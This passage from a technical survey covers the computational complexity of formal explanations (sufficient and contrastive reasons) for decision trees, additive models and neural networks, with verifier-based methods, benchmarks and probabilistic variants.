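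In the loan example, the income is one cause of the approval, and the collateral and guarantor together form another. The collateral alone is only part of a cause. Similarly, the lightning is only part of a cause of the forest fire if a dropped match would also have burned down the forest. A sufficient reason such as {1,2} need not be a cause, but by duality it contains at least one feature from every cause.

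Checking a cause is also easier in this setting if the features are binary. In general, checking a cause under the modified definition is a DP problem. With binary features, a subset-minimal candidate can change the prediction only if all its features flip, so one run of the model tests whether it does. Showing that no smaller set of flips works is harder, and is a coNP condition. Kelly and Chockler classify the binary check as coNP-complete.

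They put the check for a subset-minimal sufficient reason in the same class, which appears to be too low. Confirming that {1,2} is subset-minimal also requires inputs showing that neither feature is enough by itself, and deciding whether such inputs exist is an NP problem. For example, a model might output 1 if a = 1 and a formula φ is false, or if a = 0 and a formula ψ is false, where φ and ψ share no variables. At an input with a = 1 and φ false, {a} is a subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when φ is unsatisfiable and ψ is satisfiable, which is DP-complete to decide.

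Subset-minimal sets may not match actual causes when features influence one another. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give an example with two variables A and B, where A copies B and the outcome occurs if either is 1. Let B mean that an applicant has a job and A that she receives a salary. If we treat these as unrelated inputs, the only subset-minimal contrastive reason for an approval is {A,B}. In the causal model, losing the job also ends the salary, so the job alone is a cause and the salary is not part of any cause. Yet the salary is sufficient for approval. Chockler and Halpern prove that a subset-minimal sufficient set always contains part of a cause if the features are independent and can take every combination of values, and some combination changes the outcome.

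Including hidden neurons in the causal model can also break the link, even if the inputs are independent. Suppose a network computes the loan decision with a hidden neuron H that checks for a guarantor only when there is no collateral:

- H = x3 and not x2
- f = x1 and (x2 or H)

This is the same function as before. For the applicant with all three features, H is 0. If we remove the collateral and hold H at 0, the model rejects her. The collateral is therefore a cause by itself. The guarantor, like Billy's throw in the rock-throwing example, is not part of any cause. The contrastive reasons stay the same because they depend only on the function the network computes.

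### How the difficulty depends on the model

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model with binary features on four questions about a prediction. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may merge, and no path through it tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A multilayer network has at least one layer of neurons between its input and output.

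| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

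For decision diagrams, an algorithm can find the smallest change by working from the leaves upwards. At each node, it records how many features must change to reach a leaf with the other answer. Following a branch counts as one change if the input would take the other branch, and as no change otherwise. For a perceptron, an algorithm can find the smallest change by flipping the features that contribute most to the current prediction.

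Counting is harder for perceptrons than for decision diagrams. For a perceptron, it amounts to counting the ways to pack items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can compute the count exactly if the weights are small whole numbers, and can approximate it even if they are not. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks.

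Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question for the first kind falls in a strictly lower complexity class. By this measure, decision diagrams are more interpretable than networks on all four questions, while perceptrons are more interpretable than decision diagrams on one question and less interpretable on another. They do not claim that the measure captures what people find easy to understand.

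Depth also affects how hard the problem is, although the table cannot show this because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale from parameterized complexity to prove that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36. Their result assumes that the classes on that scale are all different, and it applies to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

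### Why the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list every subset-minimal contrastive reason for a decision tree's prediction in polynomial time. Each leaf that gives the other answer yields one candidate, the set of features that would have to change for the input to reach that leaf. Removing every candidate that contains a smaller one leaves the full list, which has at most one entry per leaf. By the duality, a smallest sufficient reason is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every entry, so the difficulty lies in finding this smallest hitting set.

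To prove that this choice is NP-hard, Barceló and colleagues use Dominating Set on directed graphs without cycles. The problem is to find k vertices such that every other vertex has an arrow from one of them. They give each vertex a feature and order the vertices so that all arrows point forward. The tree tests the features from last to first and outputs 1 if they are all 1. When it first reaches a vertex v whose feature is 0, it tests the features of the vertices that have arrows to v and outputs 1 only if at least one of them is 1.

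At the input where every feature is 1, the prediction can change only if some vertex v and all the vertices with arrows to it become 0. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the dominating sets, which contain, for every vertex v, either v or a vertex with an arrow to it. For example, if a graph has arrows from a to b and from a to c, {a} is both a dominating set and a sufficient reason.

The translation keeps k the same, and this version of Dominating Set is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. So even for trees, knowing that a small reason exists does not make it fast to find in general. But if each contrastive reason has at most d features, the branching algorithm for Vertex Cover also works here, with at most d^k branches. For d = 10 and k = 5, that is 100,000 branches, regardless of how many features the model has.

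Combining trees into an ensemble makes the problem harder. Each small tree can represent one clause of a logical formula, and a vote among the trees can join the clauses, so even checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason becomes coNP-hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) credits Ordyniak and colleagues, among others, with extending the hardness results for smallest explanations to tree ensembles.

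For multilayer networks, choosing the features and checking that they are sufficient are both hard, which puts the question in Σ2P. To prove that it is as hard as any problem in this class, Barceló and colleagues start from a problem about formulas of the form "t1 or t2 or … or tn", where each term joins conditions (variables or their negations) with "and". Making the last term true makes the whole formula true. The problem is to decide whether some k of the conditions in that term are enough by themselves to make the whole formula true.

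If a network simply computes the formula, a smallest sufficient reason at an input that satisfies the last term might use features that are not in that term. For example, the last term of "x3 or (x1 and x2)" is "x1 and x2". At the input where all three variables are 1, {3} is a sufficient reason of size one, but neither x1 = 1 nor x2 = 1 is sufficient by itself.

Barceló and colleagues solve this by making k + 1 copies of the formula and joining them with "and". All the copies share the variables in the last term, but each has its own version of every other variable. A reason with at most k features cannot include an unshared variable from every copy, so in at least one copy it must make the formula true using only conditions from the last term.

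### Greedy deletion

If the smallest reason is too hard to compute, we can still look for a subset-minimal one by greedy deletion, the pruning method the engineer used on her spam filter. For the loan, greedy deletion keeps the income, removes the collateral because {1,3} is sufficient without it, and keeps the guarantor because income alone is not sufficient. After three checks, the result is {1,3}.

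One check per feature is enough to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. For a neural network, engineers can run each check with a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one subset-minimal contrastive reason takes only a logarithmic number of solver calls, while every known method for finding a sufficient reason needs a linear number in the worst case.

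Greedy deletion can return a sufficient reason much larger than the smallest one. Take a neuron with 100 binary inputs, a and b1 to b99, that outputs 1 if 10a + b1 + … + b99 ≥ 10. At the input where every feature is 1, {a} is a sufficient reason, and so is any set of ten b's. Suppose greedy deletion goes through the features in random order. It removes every b that it tries before a. If at least ten b's are left when it reaches a, it removes a too and ends up with ten b's. This happens if a is among the first 90 features in the order, so nine times out of ten the result is ten times larger than necessary.

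If we replace both 10s in the formula with 99s, deletion can return 99 features when one is enough, but only if it tries to remove a first. For a single neuron, we can avoid this problem by removing the least important features first. In our example, this always leaves {a}.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a sufficient reason within a factor of 100 of the smallest for multilayer networks. Given a formula φ made of clauses joined by "and", we can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when a = 1 and φ is false in each of 100 copies, each with its own variables. We then explain the output for an input that has a = 1 and violates a clause in every copy. If φ is unsatisfiable, {a} is a sufficient reason. If φ is satisfiable, a sufficient reason must contain a and at least one feature from every copy, since otherwise we could change the output by making φ true in a copy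 with no features in the reason. The smallest reason therefore has either one feature or at least 101, so a method that always came within a factor of 100 would decide whether φ is satisfiable. Using more copies rules out larger factors. The argument does not apply to methods that call a SAT solver, because the solver could decide φ directly.

### Models that add up separate scores

The ranking method for single neurons extends to additive models, which compute a score for each feature separately, add the scores and compare the total with a threshold. Each score can be any function of its feature, such as a smooth curve or a small neural network. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how hard it is to explain these models' predictions.

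Suppose an applicant's total is 4 points above the threshold. Changing her income could lower the total by at most 5 points, changing her collateral by 3 and changing her age by 1. If her age and collateral are both free to vary, the total can fall by at most 4 points and still reaches the threshold. Freeing her income as well could take the total below the threshold, so the smallest sufficient reason is her income alone. In general, we can find a smallest sufficient reason by freeing features one at a time, starting with those that could lower the total least, and stopping before the total could fall below the threshold.

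The hard part is finding the largest loss for each feature. If each feature has only a few possible values, we can try them all, so finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time whatever functions compute the scores. It also takes polynomial time for continuous features if the functions are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. If neural networks or boosted trees compute the scores and the features have a large or continuous range, the problem is coNP-hard, because finding the lowest score for even one feature can be hard. Sorting incomes into ten bands before training such a model therefore makes its predictions much easier to explain.

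### Explaining the whole model

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every input. It explains the model as a whole rather than one prediction. For the loan model, the set must include all three features, since changing any one of them changes the prediction for some applicant.

The only subset-minimal global sufficient reason is the set of all features that can change the prediction on at least one input. Leaving out any of these features would allow a prediction to change, while changing the other features one at a time never changes a prediction. Greedy deletion therefore finds this set regardless of the order in which it considers features, and the set is also the smallest global sufficient reason.

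This makes the smallest global reason easier to find for networks than the smallest reason for one prediction. To show that more than k features matter, we only need one pair of inputs for each of k + 1 features, where the two inputs differ only in that feature and get different predictions. Deciding whether a global reason of size at most k exists is therefore in coNP, while the same question for a single prediction is Σ2P-complete. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) calls a kind of model more globally interpretable when the global question is strictly easier than the one for a single prediction.

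A global contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction for any input. In the loan model, {1,2} is such a set, because removing income turns any approval into a rejection, and adding both income and collateral turns any rejection into an approval. Checking a global contrastive reason means deciding whether, for every input, there exists a change to those features that flips the prediction. This "for all, there exists" form defines the class Π2P, whereas checking a contrastive reason for a single prediction is in NP.

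Even finding out whether a single feature matters can be hard. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that deciding whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete for additive models whose features each have a few possible values. The feature matters only if the other features' scores can add up to a total close enough to the threshold, and checking this resembles the problem of finding numbers with a given sum. If the features are continuous and their scores vary smoothly, the possible totals fill a range, so computing its ends is enough.

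A global sufficient reason often tells us little because it includes nearly every feature, as Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They study versions that only have to hold with high probability on average.

### Keeping to realistic inputs

These definitions let the free features take any values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the lender accepts applications only from people with collateral or a guarantor. Among these applicants, income alone is a sufficient reason for approval, and {2,3} is no longer contrastive, because nobody who lacks both can apply. A sufficient reason always stays sufficient when the inputs are limited, and smaller sets often become sufficient. The duality still holds, because its proof works for any set of allowed inputs.

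Considering only realistic inputs can make an explanation harder to check. Suppose a model approves every applicant with an income and rejects everyone else. If all inputs are allowed, removing an applicant's income obviously turns an approval into a rejection. But if a logical formula defines which applicants are realistic, finding out whether any realistic applicant has no income can require solving a satisfiability problem.

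Another option is to count only the inputs in a dataset as realistic. We can then test a set of features by checking whether any row that matches the applicant on those features gets a different prediction. Finding the smallest set is still NP-hard, but the standard greedy method for hitting sets finds one whose size is within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of rows of the smallest possible. But when there are many features, few rows match the applicant on more than a handful of them, so a small set may pass only because the dataset contains no counterexample.

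Tools for explaining image classifiers usually test a set of pixels by replacing all the others with fixed values, such as black. Kelly and Chockler use this approach to find small sets of pixels that preserve a classification. Across three networks and three datasets, these sets covered about 4% of the image on average. But a network can be much less confident when given only these pixels. One network's confidence that a picture showed a washbasin fell from 60% to 4%, although "washbasin" was still its top answer.

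This test is not monotone, because a set of pixels that passes can fail after we add more of the original image. In one case, a small set of pixels was enough for a network to classify an image as a ladybug, but restoring a few more changed the classification to a newt. Greedy deletion can therefore stop at a set that contains a smaller one that passes. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size for every network when the replacement values come from a dataset, even if the dataset has only one row.

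## Explanations certified by neural network verifiers

Greedy deletion needs only one sufficiency check per feature, but each check on a neural network covers far more inputs than anyone could try. Engineers therefore give the checks to a verifier, which either proves a property for every input in a region or finds a counterexample.

Suppose a network classifies a 784-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit as a 7, and we want to know whether a set S of pixels is a sufficient reason. We fix the pixels in S, let every other pixel vary within some range, and use the verifier to search for an image for which the network scores another digit at least as high as 7. S is sufficient if the verifier proves that no such image exists, and insufficient if it finds one.

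Most of the experiments below let each free pixel vary only within a small radius, between 0.001 and 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A smaller region is easier to verify, but S is then sufficient only within that region. If no change within the region can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient.

### Exact answers and quick bounds

Exact verification means deciding whether a counterexample exists. This is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, s) for a weighted sum s. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021). A set of features is sufficient when no counterexample exists, so checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, as it was for binary features.

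With continuous inputs, a certificate can list the active neurons, which are those whose sums are positive. For any one list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But a network with m neurons has up to 2^m lists.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, use this idea to prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason is still Σ2P-complete when the inputs are continuous. They also show that, for n features, getting within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest size is Σ2P-hard. Under standard assumptions, even a perfect, instant verifier would therefore not let a method that makes a polynomial number of queries guarantee a reason that close to the smallest.

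One exact method writes the query as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. If a neuron's sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y and a switch z satisfy:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ s − l·(1 − z)

Setting z = 1 forces y = s, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of switch settings.

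Bound propagation avoids this search by computing a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. A small network adapted from Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, shows how it works. The network has inputs a and b and two classes:

- h1 = max(0, a + b) and h2 = max(0, a − b)
- score of class 1 = h1 + h2
- score of class 2 = h1 − h2

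At a = 0.7 and b = 0.2 the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 1. We allow a to vary between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between 0.2 and 0.25. If only b varies, h1 stays between 0.9 and 0.95 and h2 between 0.45 and 0.5. Class 1 then scores at least 1.35 and class 2 at most 0.5, which proves that {a} is sufficient.

If we free only a, the computed range is 0.6 to 1.4 for class 1 and 0 to 0.8 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. In fact, class 1 always wins, because its lead is 2·h2, which is positive whenever a is greater than b. The method cannot show this because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on a.

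Linear bounds are more precise because they keep each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, so shared terms can cancel. Here they give a lead of 2(a − b), which is at least 0.1 even when both inputs are free. They can still be loose when a neuron may be either active or inactive, and the errors accumulate in deep networks.

Both kinds of bound take polynomial time to compute. They are sound (whatever they prove is true) but incomplete (they fail to prove some true statements).

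### What happens when a check fails

Greedy deletion removes a feature only when the verifier proves that the remaining features are sufficient. The feature therefore stays after an undecided check or a timeout, just as it does after a counterexample. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain redundant features. In the small network, no feature needs to be fixed, because a is greater than b throughout the region. Deletion with interval bounds frees b but not a, so it returns {a}.

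Gomes and colleagues avoid this problem by sending undecided checks to an exact solver. The ranges they have already computed simplify the exact solver's calculations. For example, if a neuron's sum is certainly positive or certainly negative, the solver no longer needs that neuron's switch. Their explanations are identical to those of the exact method. On a digit classifier with six layers of 12 neurons, the average time per explanation fell from about 19 seconds to 2. On the smallest networks, computing the ranges took more time than it saved.

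### Checking a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each query needs by shrinking the network. The algorithm merges neurons that behave similarly on the region and adds an error range large enough to cover the difference. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the set of fixed features is sufficient for the original network too.

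If the ranges overlap, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the smaller network and runs it through the original. If the original's prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the counterexample is an artefact of merging, so the algorithm splits some merged neurons and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time until it has either determined whether the feature has to stay or restored the full network.

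In a simplified example with three features, fixing features 2 and 3 and merging all three hidden neurons gives a range of 31 to 59 for the predicted class and 12 to 28 for the other class. These ranges don't overlap, so feature 1 can be freed. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges widen to 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap. Splitting one neuron off narrows them to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

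Bassan and colleagues compared this algorithm with ordinary greedy deletion on three image classifiers. The MNIST (handwritten digits) network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (traffic signs) networks each have two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. The table gives the average explanation size after a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 seconds for GTSRB.

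| Dataset | Time, deletion | Time, with merging | Pixels at limit, deletion | Pixels at limit, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,180 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Given enough time and a verifier that can settle every query on the full network, both methods return the same subset-minimal explanation. The time limit makes the sizes differ, because any pixel the algorithm has not freed when time runs out stays in the explanation. Even with merging, explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours.

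Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two methods that try a set of features on sampled inputs. Both were faster than verification on most of the datasets, but at most 25% of their explanations on any dataset were sufficient.

### Freeing many features at once

Another way to save time is to free several features with one calculation. Testing them separately and then freeing them together would be unsound. For example, the loan applicant from the previous section would keep her approval if she lost either her collateral or her guarantor, but not if she lost both.

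Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this problem with linear bounds, which limit how much each free feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival. Suppose the lead is at least 10 points over one rival and 20 over another, and three features could reduce these leads by the following amounts:

| Feature | Loss against rival 1 | Loss against rival 2 |
|---|---|---|
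| p | 2 | 8 |
| q | 7 | 4 |
| r | 3 | 3 |

Freeing p and r together loses at most 5 points against the first rival and 11 against the second, so one calculation certifies both. Freeing q as well would raise the possible loss against the first rival to 12, which is too much.

Finding the largest set that fits within the leads is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are several rivals. FAME instead picks features greedily, starting with those that use up the smallest share of any lead. Here it picks r and then p. In experiments on the four small networks below, one round of this method freed, on average, at most about nine fewer features than the optimum.

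When every feature can vary at once, the bounds are often too loose to certify the removal of many features. FAME therefore starts by computing bounds for changes to at most m features at a time. It removes a batch of up to m features from the explanation, recomputes the bounds and repeats. It then tests the remaining features one by one. The result is an abstract minimal explanation, meaning that these bounds cannot certify the removal of any further single feature, though an exact verifier might still remove some.

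Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a leading method that uses an exact verifier, on images for which small changes could alter the prediction. The networks were tiny, and the fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

| Network | VERIX+ features | VERIX+ time | FAME features | FAME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
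| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME's explanations were smaller on three of the four networks, even though VERIX+ removes every feature that its verifier shows to be redundant. This can happen because the two methods free features in different orders. When Boumazouza and colleagues passed FAME's results to the exact verifier, it removed fewer than nine further features on average for every network. Using incomplete bounds therefore made the explanations only slightly larger here, but these networks are much shallower than those in common use.

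### Networks with a separate part for each feature

In a neural additive model, a separate small neural network computes each feature's score. The previous section's method for additive models ranks features by the most each could lower the total and frees them in that order, smallest first. Finding these amounts exactly can be hard when neural networks compute the scores.

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) observe that it is enough to know the order of the features by largest loss. Their algorithm uses a verifier to narrow the range for each feature's largest loss, halving it with each query, and stops when the ranges no longer overlap. For example, the order is settled if the largest loss is between 4 and 6 points for an applicant's income, between 2 and 3.5 for her collateral, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for her age. These queries take relatively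 little compute because each involves a small network with one input, and they can run in parallel.

The algorithm then uses binary search to find how many features it can free from the start of the list. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten queries on the whole model. Because the list is sorted, every feature after the first failure is at least as harmful as the one that failed, and the result is a minimum sufficient reason. In an arbitrary order, a harmless feature might come after a harmful one, so stopping at the first failure could leave redundant features in the explanation.

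On a breast cancer dataset, Bassan and colleagues' new algorithm found reasons with an average of 4 features in 36 seconds, while greedy deletion took over 600 seconds and returned about 16 features. On a credit dataset, deletion in order of sensitivity produced reasons almost as small as the minimum (3.8 features for both, after rounding), but took 408 seconds, compared with 133 for the new algorithm. On a dataset of home-loan applicants, the new algorithm was slower than deletion (318 seconds against 250), but its reasons had 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

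People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's score at sampled points. To test this approach, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations took five to seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a score that is deep enough to change the prediction.

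### Spiking networks and the choice of encoding

How a query is written can matter as much as the network. In a binary spiking network, each neuron either fires or stays silent at each time step. It adds up its incoming signals, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets to zero. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) translates such a network into a structural causal model with one true-or-false variable for each neuron at each time step and the input pixels as exogenous variables.

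Greedy deletion then finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason for which output neurons fire. A SAT solver works only with logical formulas, so each neuron's equation has to list the sets of inputs that are large enough to make it fire. A neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10 has 184,756 sets of exactly ten inputs. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, so the equation can state that the sum of the inputs is at least 10.

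For networks that distinguish three digits and have 8 to 32 hidden neurons, the average search took 5.8 to 11.1 hours with the SAT encoding and 192 to 491 seconds with the SMT encoding. The explanations contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels.

Kar and colleagues prove that these explanations never include a pixel with no connection to the hidden layer. SHAP, a popular method that estimates each feature's importance from samples, lacks this guarantee. Between 37% and 57% of the pixels it marked as relevant were unconnected to the hidden layer, depending on the sample size.

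### Training a network to give its own reasons

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues avoid searching altogether by training networks to output a score for each feature along with the prediction. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features outside that reason changed. The training penalises wrong predictions, changes in the prediction on the second pass, and large reasons.

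To make the reasons hold throughout a region, training uses an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes to the free features that would flip the prediction. The network learns to keep its prediction on the inputs the attack finds. With each pixel allowed to move by up to 0.12, the reasons covered an average of 1.4% of the pixels on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ImageNet model was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and producing a reason took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

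This approach does not prove that the reasons are sufficient. The reasons withstood attack on 99% of test images for MNIST, 90% for CIFAR-10 and 81% for ImageNet. A successful attack shows that a reason is not sufficient, but a failed attack may have missed a counterexample. The reasons are also not guaranteed to be subset-minimal.

Results for Anchors suggest that explanations can pass tests far more often than they can be proved correct. Its explanations withstood attack on 97.5% of MNIST images in these experiments, but only 25% passed the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and regions differed.

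The method also requires training a new network, which takes about twice the usual computation or more, so it cannot explain a model that is already in use. Accuracy rose slightly on MNIST, but fell by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. For a network small enough to verify, an engineer could combine the two approaches by checking the proposed reason with a single query and then pruning it.

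### How large the networks are and what the proofs cover

One of the larger networks with proved explanations is the CIFAR-10 classifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which has over four million weights. The one with the most complex structure is ResNet-2B, another CIFAR-10 classifier, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, a few thousand neurons and some connections that skip layers. Boumazouza and colleagues ran FAME on it, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255. The exact method ran out of time or memory. One round of batch freeing released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds released an average of 476 in 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. For the full pipeline they report only 241, and they don't explain why adding a step that can only free pixels would lower the number. Either figure leaves more than half the image in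 the explanation.

These proofs cover a region around one input, and the size of the explanation depends on the region's radius. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average MNIST explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. The proof shows only that slight changes to the pixels outside the explanation cannot alter the prediction. A larger change, such as painting one of them black, might still alter it, so these pixels are not necessarily irrelevant.

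Gomes et al. and Kar et al. prove stronger guarantees, because they let free features take any value in their full range. But their networks are much smaller, with at most 16 neurons per layer in Gomes et al. and 128 hidden neurons in Kar et al.

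## Explanations that hold with high probability

An exact sufficient reason must keep the prediction the same under every possible change to the free features, so one rare counterexample can force extra features into it. We can relax this requirement by tolerating a small share of counterexamples. A set of features is a δ-sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when we fix those features at their actual values and draw the others at random.

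Take the loan model again, f = x1 and (x2 or x3), where x1 is income, x2 collateral and x3 a guarantor. The applicant has all three. If each free feature is a fair coin toss, her approval holds with these probabilities:

| Fixed features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| collateral, guarantor or both | 1/2 |
| income | 3/4 |
| income and at least one of the others | 1 |

Certainty takes two features, but income alone is enough for anyone who accepts δ = 0.75.

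An explanation can also hold with high probability and still be uninformative. The neuron in an earlier example outputs 1 if 10a + b1 + … + b99 ≥ 10. If each input is set by a coin toss, about fifty of the b's equal 1, and fewer than one random input in 10^17 gives a 0. The empty set is therefore a δ-sufficient reason for the output 1 for practically any δ below 1. A δ-sufficient reason is informative only if δ is well above the share of all random inputs that get the same prediction.

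### Estimating the probability for one set

Checking a given set is easy if a small error is acceptable. We fix its features, draw the others at random, run the model and record how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed in n independent samples differs from the true probability p by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). About 1,060 samples are therefore enough to estimate p to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

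Fewer samples are enough if none of them is a counterexample. If p were below 0.99, the chance of drawing 459 samples in a row with the same prediction would be under 1%. But sampling can never establish that p = 1, because counterexamples might be too rare to appear.

Deciding exactly whether p reaches δ is much harder. With 300 free binary features, p can fall short of δ by as little as 1 in 2^300, and no feasible number of samples would reveal the difference. Exact comparisons like this belong to the class PP, which contains questions such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true.

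### Searching for the smallest set

The search can require a lot of computation even when each estimate requires little. An image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. About 6,800 samples per set would make all the estimates accurate to within 0.05 at once, with 99% confidence, but the search would still have to cover every set.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved that, for Boolean circuits and any fixed δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Neural networks can simulate these circuits gate by gate, so under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm solves the problem for them in general. The NP part comes from choosing the set, and the PP part from checking its probability exactly. NP^PP contains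 Σ2P, the class of the same question at δ = 1. Allowing exceptions makes the exact problem harder because checking a set then requires counting counterexamples instead of only determining whether any exist.

This extra difficulty comes entirely from borderline cases, which Wäldchen and colleagues remove by introducing a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features reaches δ, and no if every such set falls below δ − γ. If the best set falls between these thresholds, either answer is acceptable. For γ = 0.05, 879 samples are enough to check a set with an error probability of at most one third, and repeating the check can make this probability arbitrarily small. The problem is then in NP^BPP, which is like NP except that the checker may use randomness and occasionally err. This class lies inside Σ2P, and it equals NP if, as many researchers believe, randomness never gives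 more than a polynomial speedup.

Choosing the set remains hard even with the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so this bound leaves almost no room for improvement in the worst case.

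The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in the choice of which features to fix. Given a formula φ, Wäldchen and colleagues build a function that outputs 1 if φ is true or if a long list of extra input bits are all 1. Each variable of φ is the AND of a group of input bits, and the input to explain is all 1s. Fixing a whole group therefore makes its variable true, while leaving the group free almost always makes the variable false, because random bits are rarely all 1. With 20 variables and groups of ten bits, the chance that at least one free group is all 1s is below 2%.

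If φ is satisfiable, fixing the groups for its true variables therefore gives a fairly small reason, with at most 200 inputs in this example. If it isn't, only the spare list can produce a 1, so a reason has to include nearly all of that list, which can be made arbitrarily long up to a polynomial limit. An algorithm that came reasonably close to the smallest size could therefore be used to tell whether φ is satisfiable. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result.

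### Why greedy deletion loses its guarantee

Greedy deletion finds subset-minimal exact reasons because the exact test is monotone. The probabilistic test isn't, because fixing another feature can lower the probability.

The model "x1 or x2" predicts 1 at the input (0,1). With nothing fixed, it predicts 1 on a random input with probability 3/4. Fixing x1 at 0 lowers this to 1/2, because the prediction then depends only on x2. At δ = 0.7, the empty set therefore passes and {1} fails. If greedy deletion tries to remove x2 first, it keeps x2 because {1} fails. It then removes x1 and stops at {2}, although the empty set is enough.

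A second pass would fix this, since x2 can be removed once x1 is gone, but repeated passes don't always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three binary features. The model outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. At the input (1,1,1), the prediction holds with probability 5/8 if all three features are free, but only 1/2 if one or two of them are fixed. With δ = 5/8, no single feature can be removed from the full set, even though all three can be removed together.

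Arenas and colleagues prove that this obstacle exists even for decision trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every tree, input and δ. The probability itself is easy to compute. If the free features are independent fair coin tosses, a random input reaches a given leaf with probability 1/2^u, where u is the number of free features on the path, or with probability 0 if a fixed feature blocks the path. The total is the sum of these probabilities over the leaves that give the same output as the original input.

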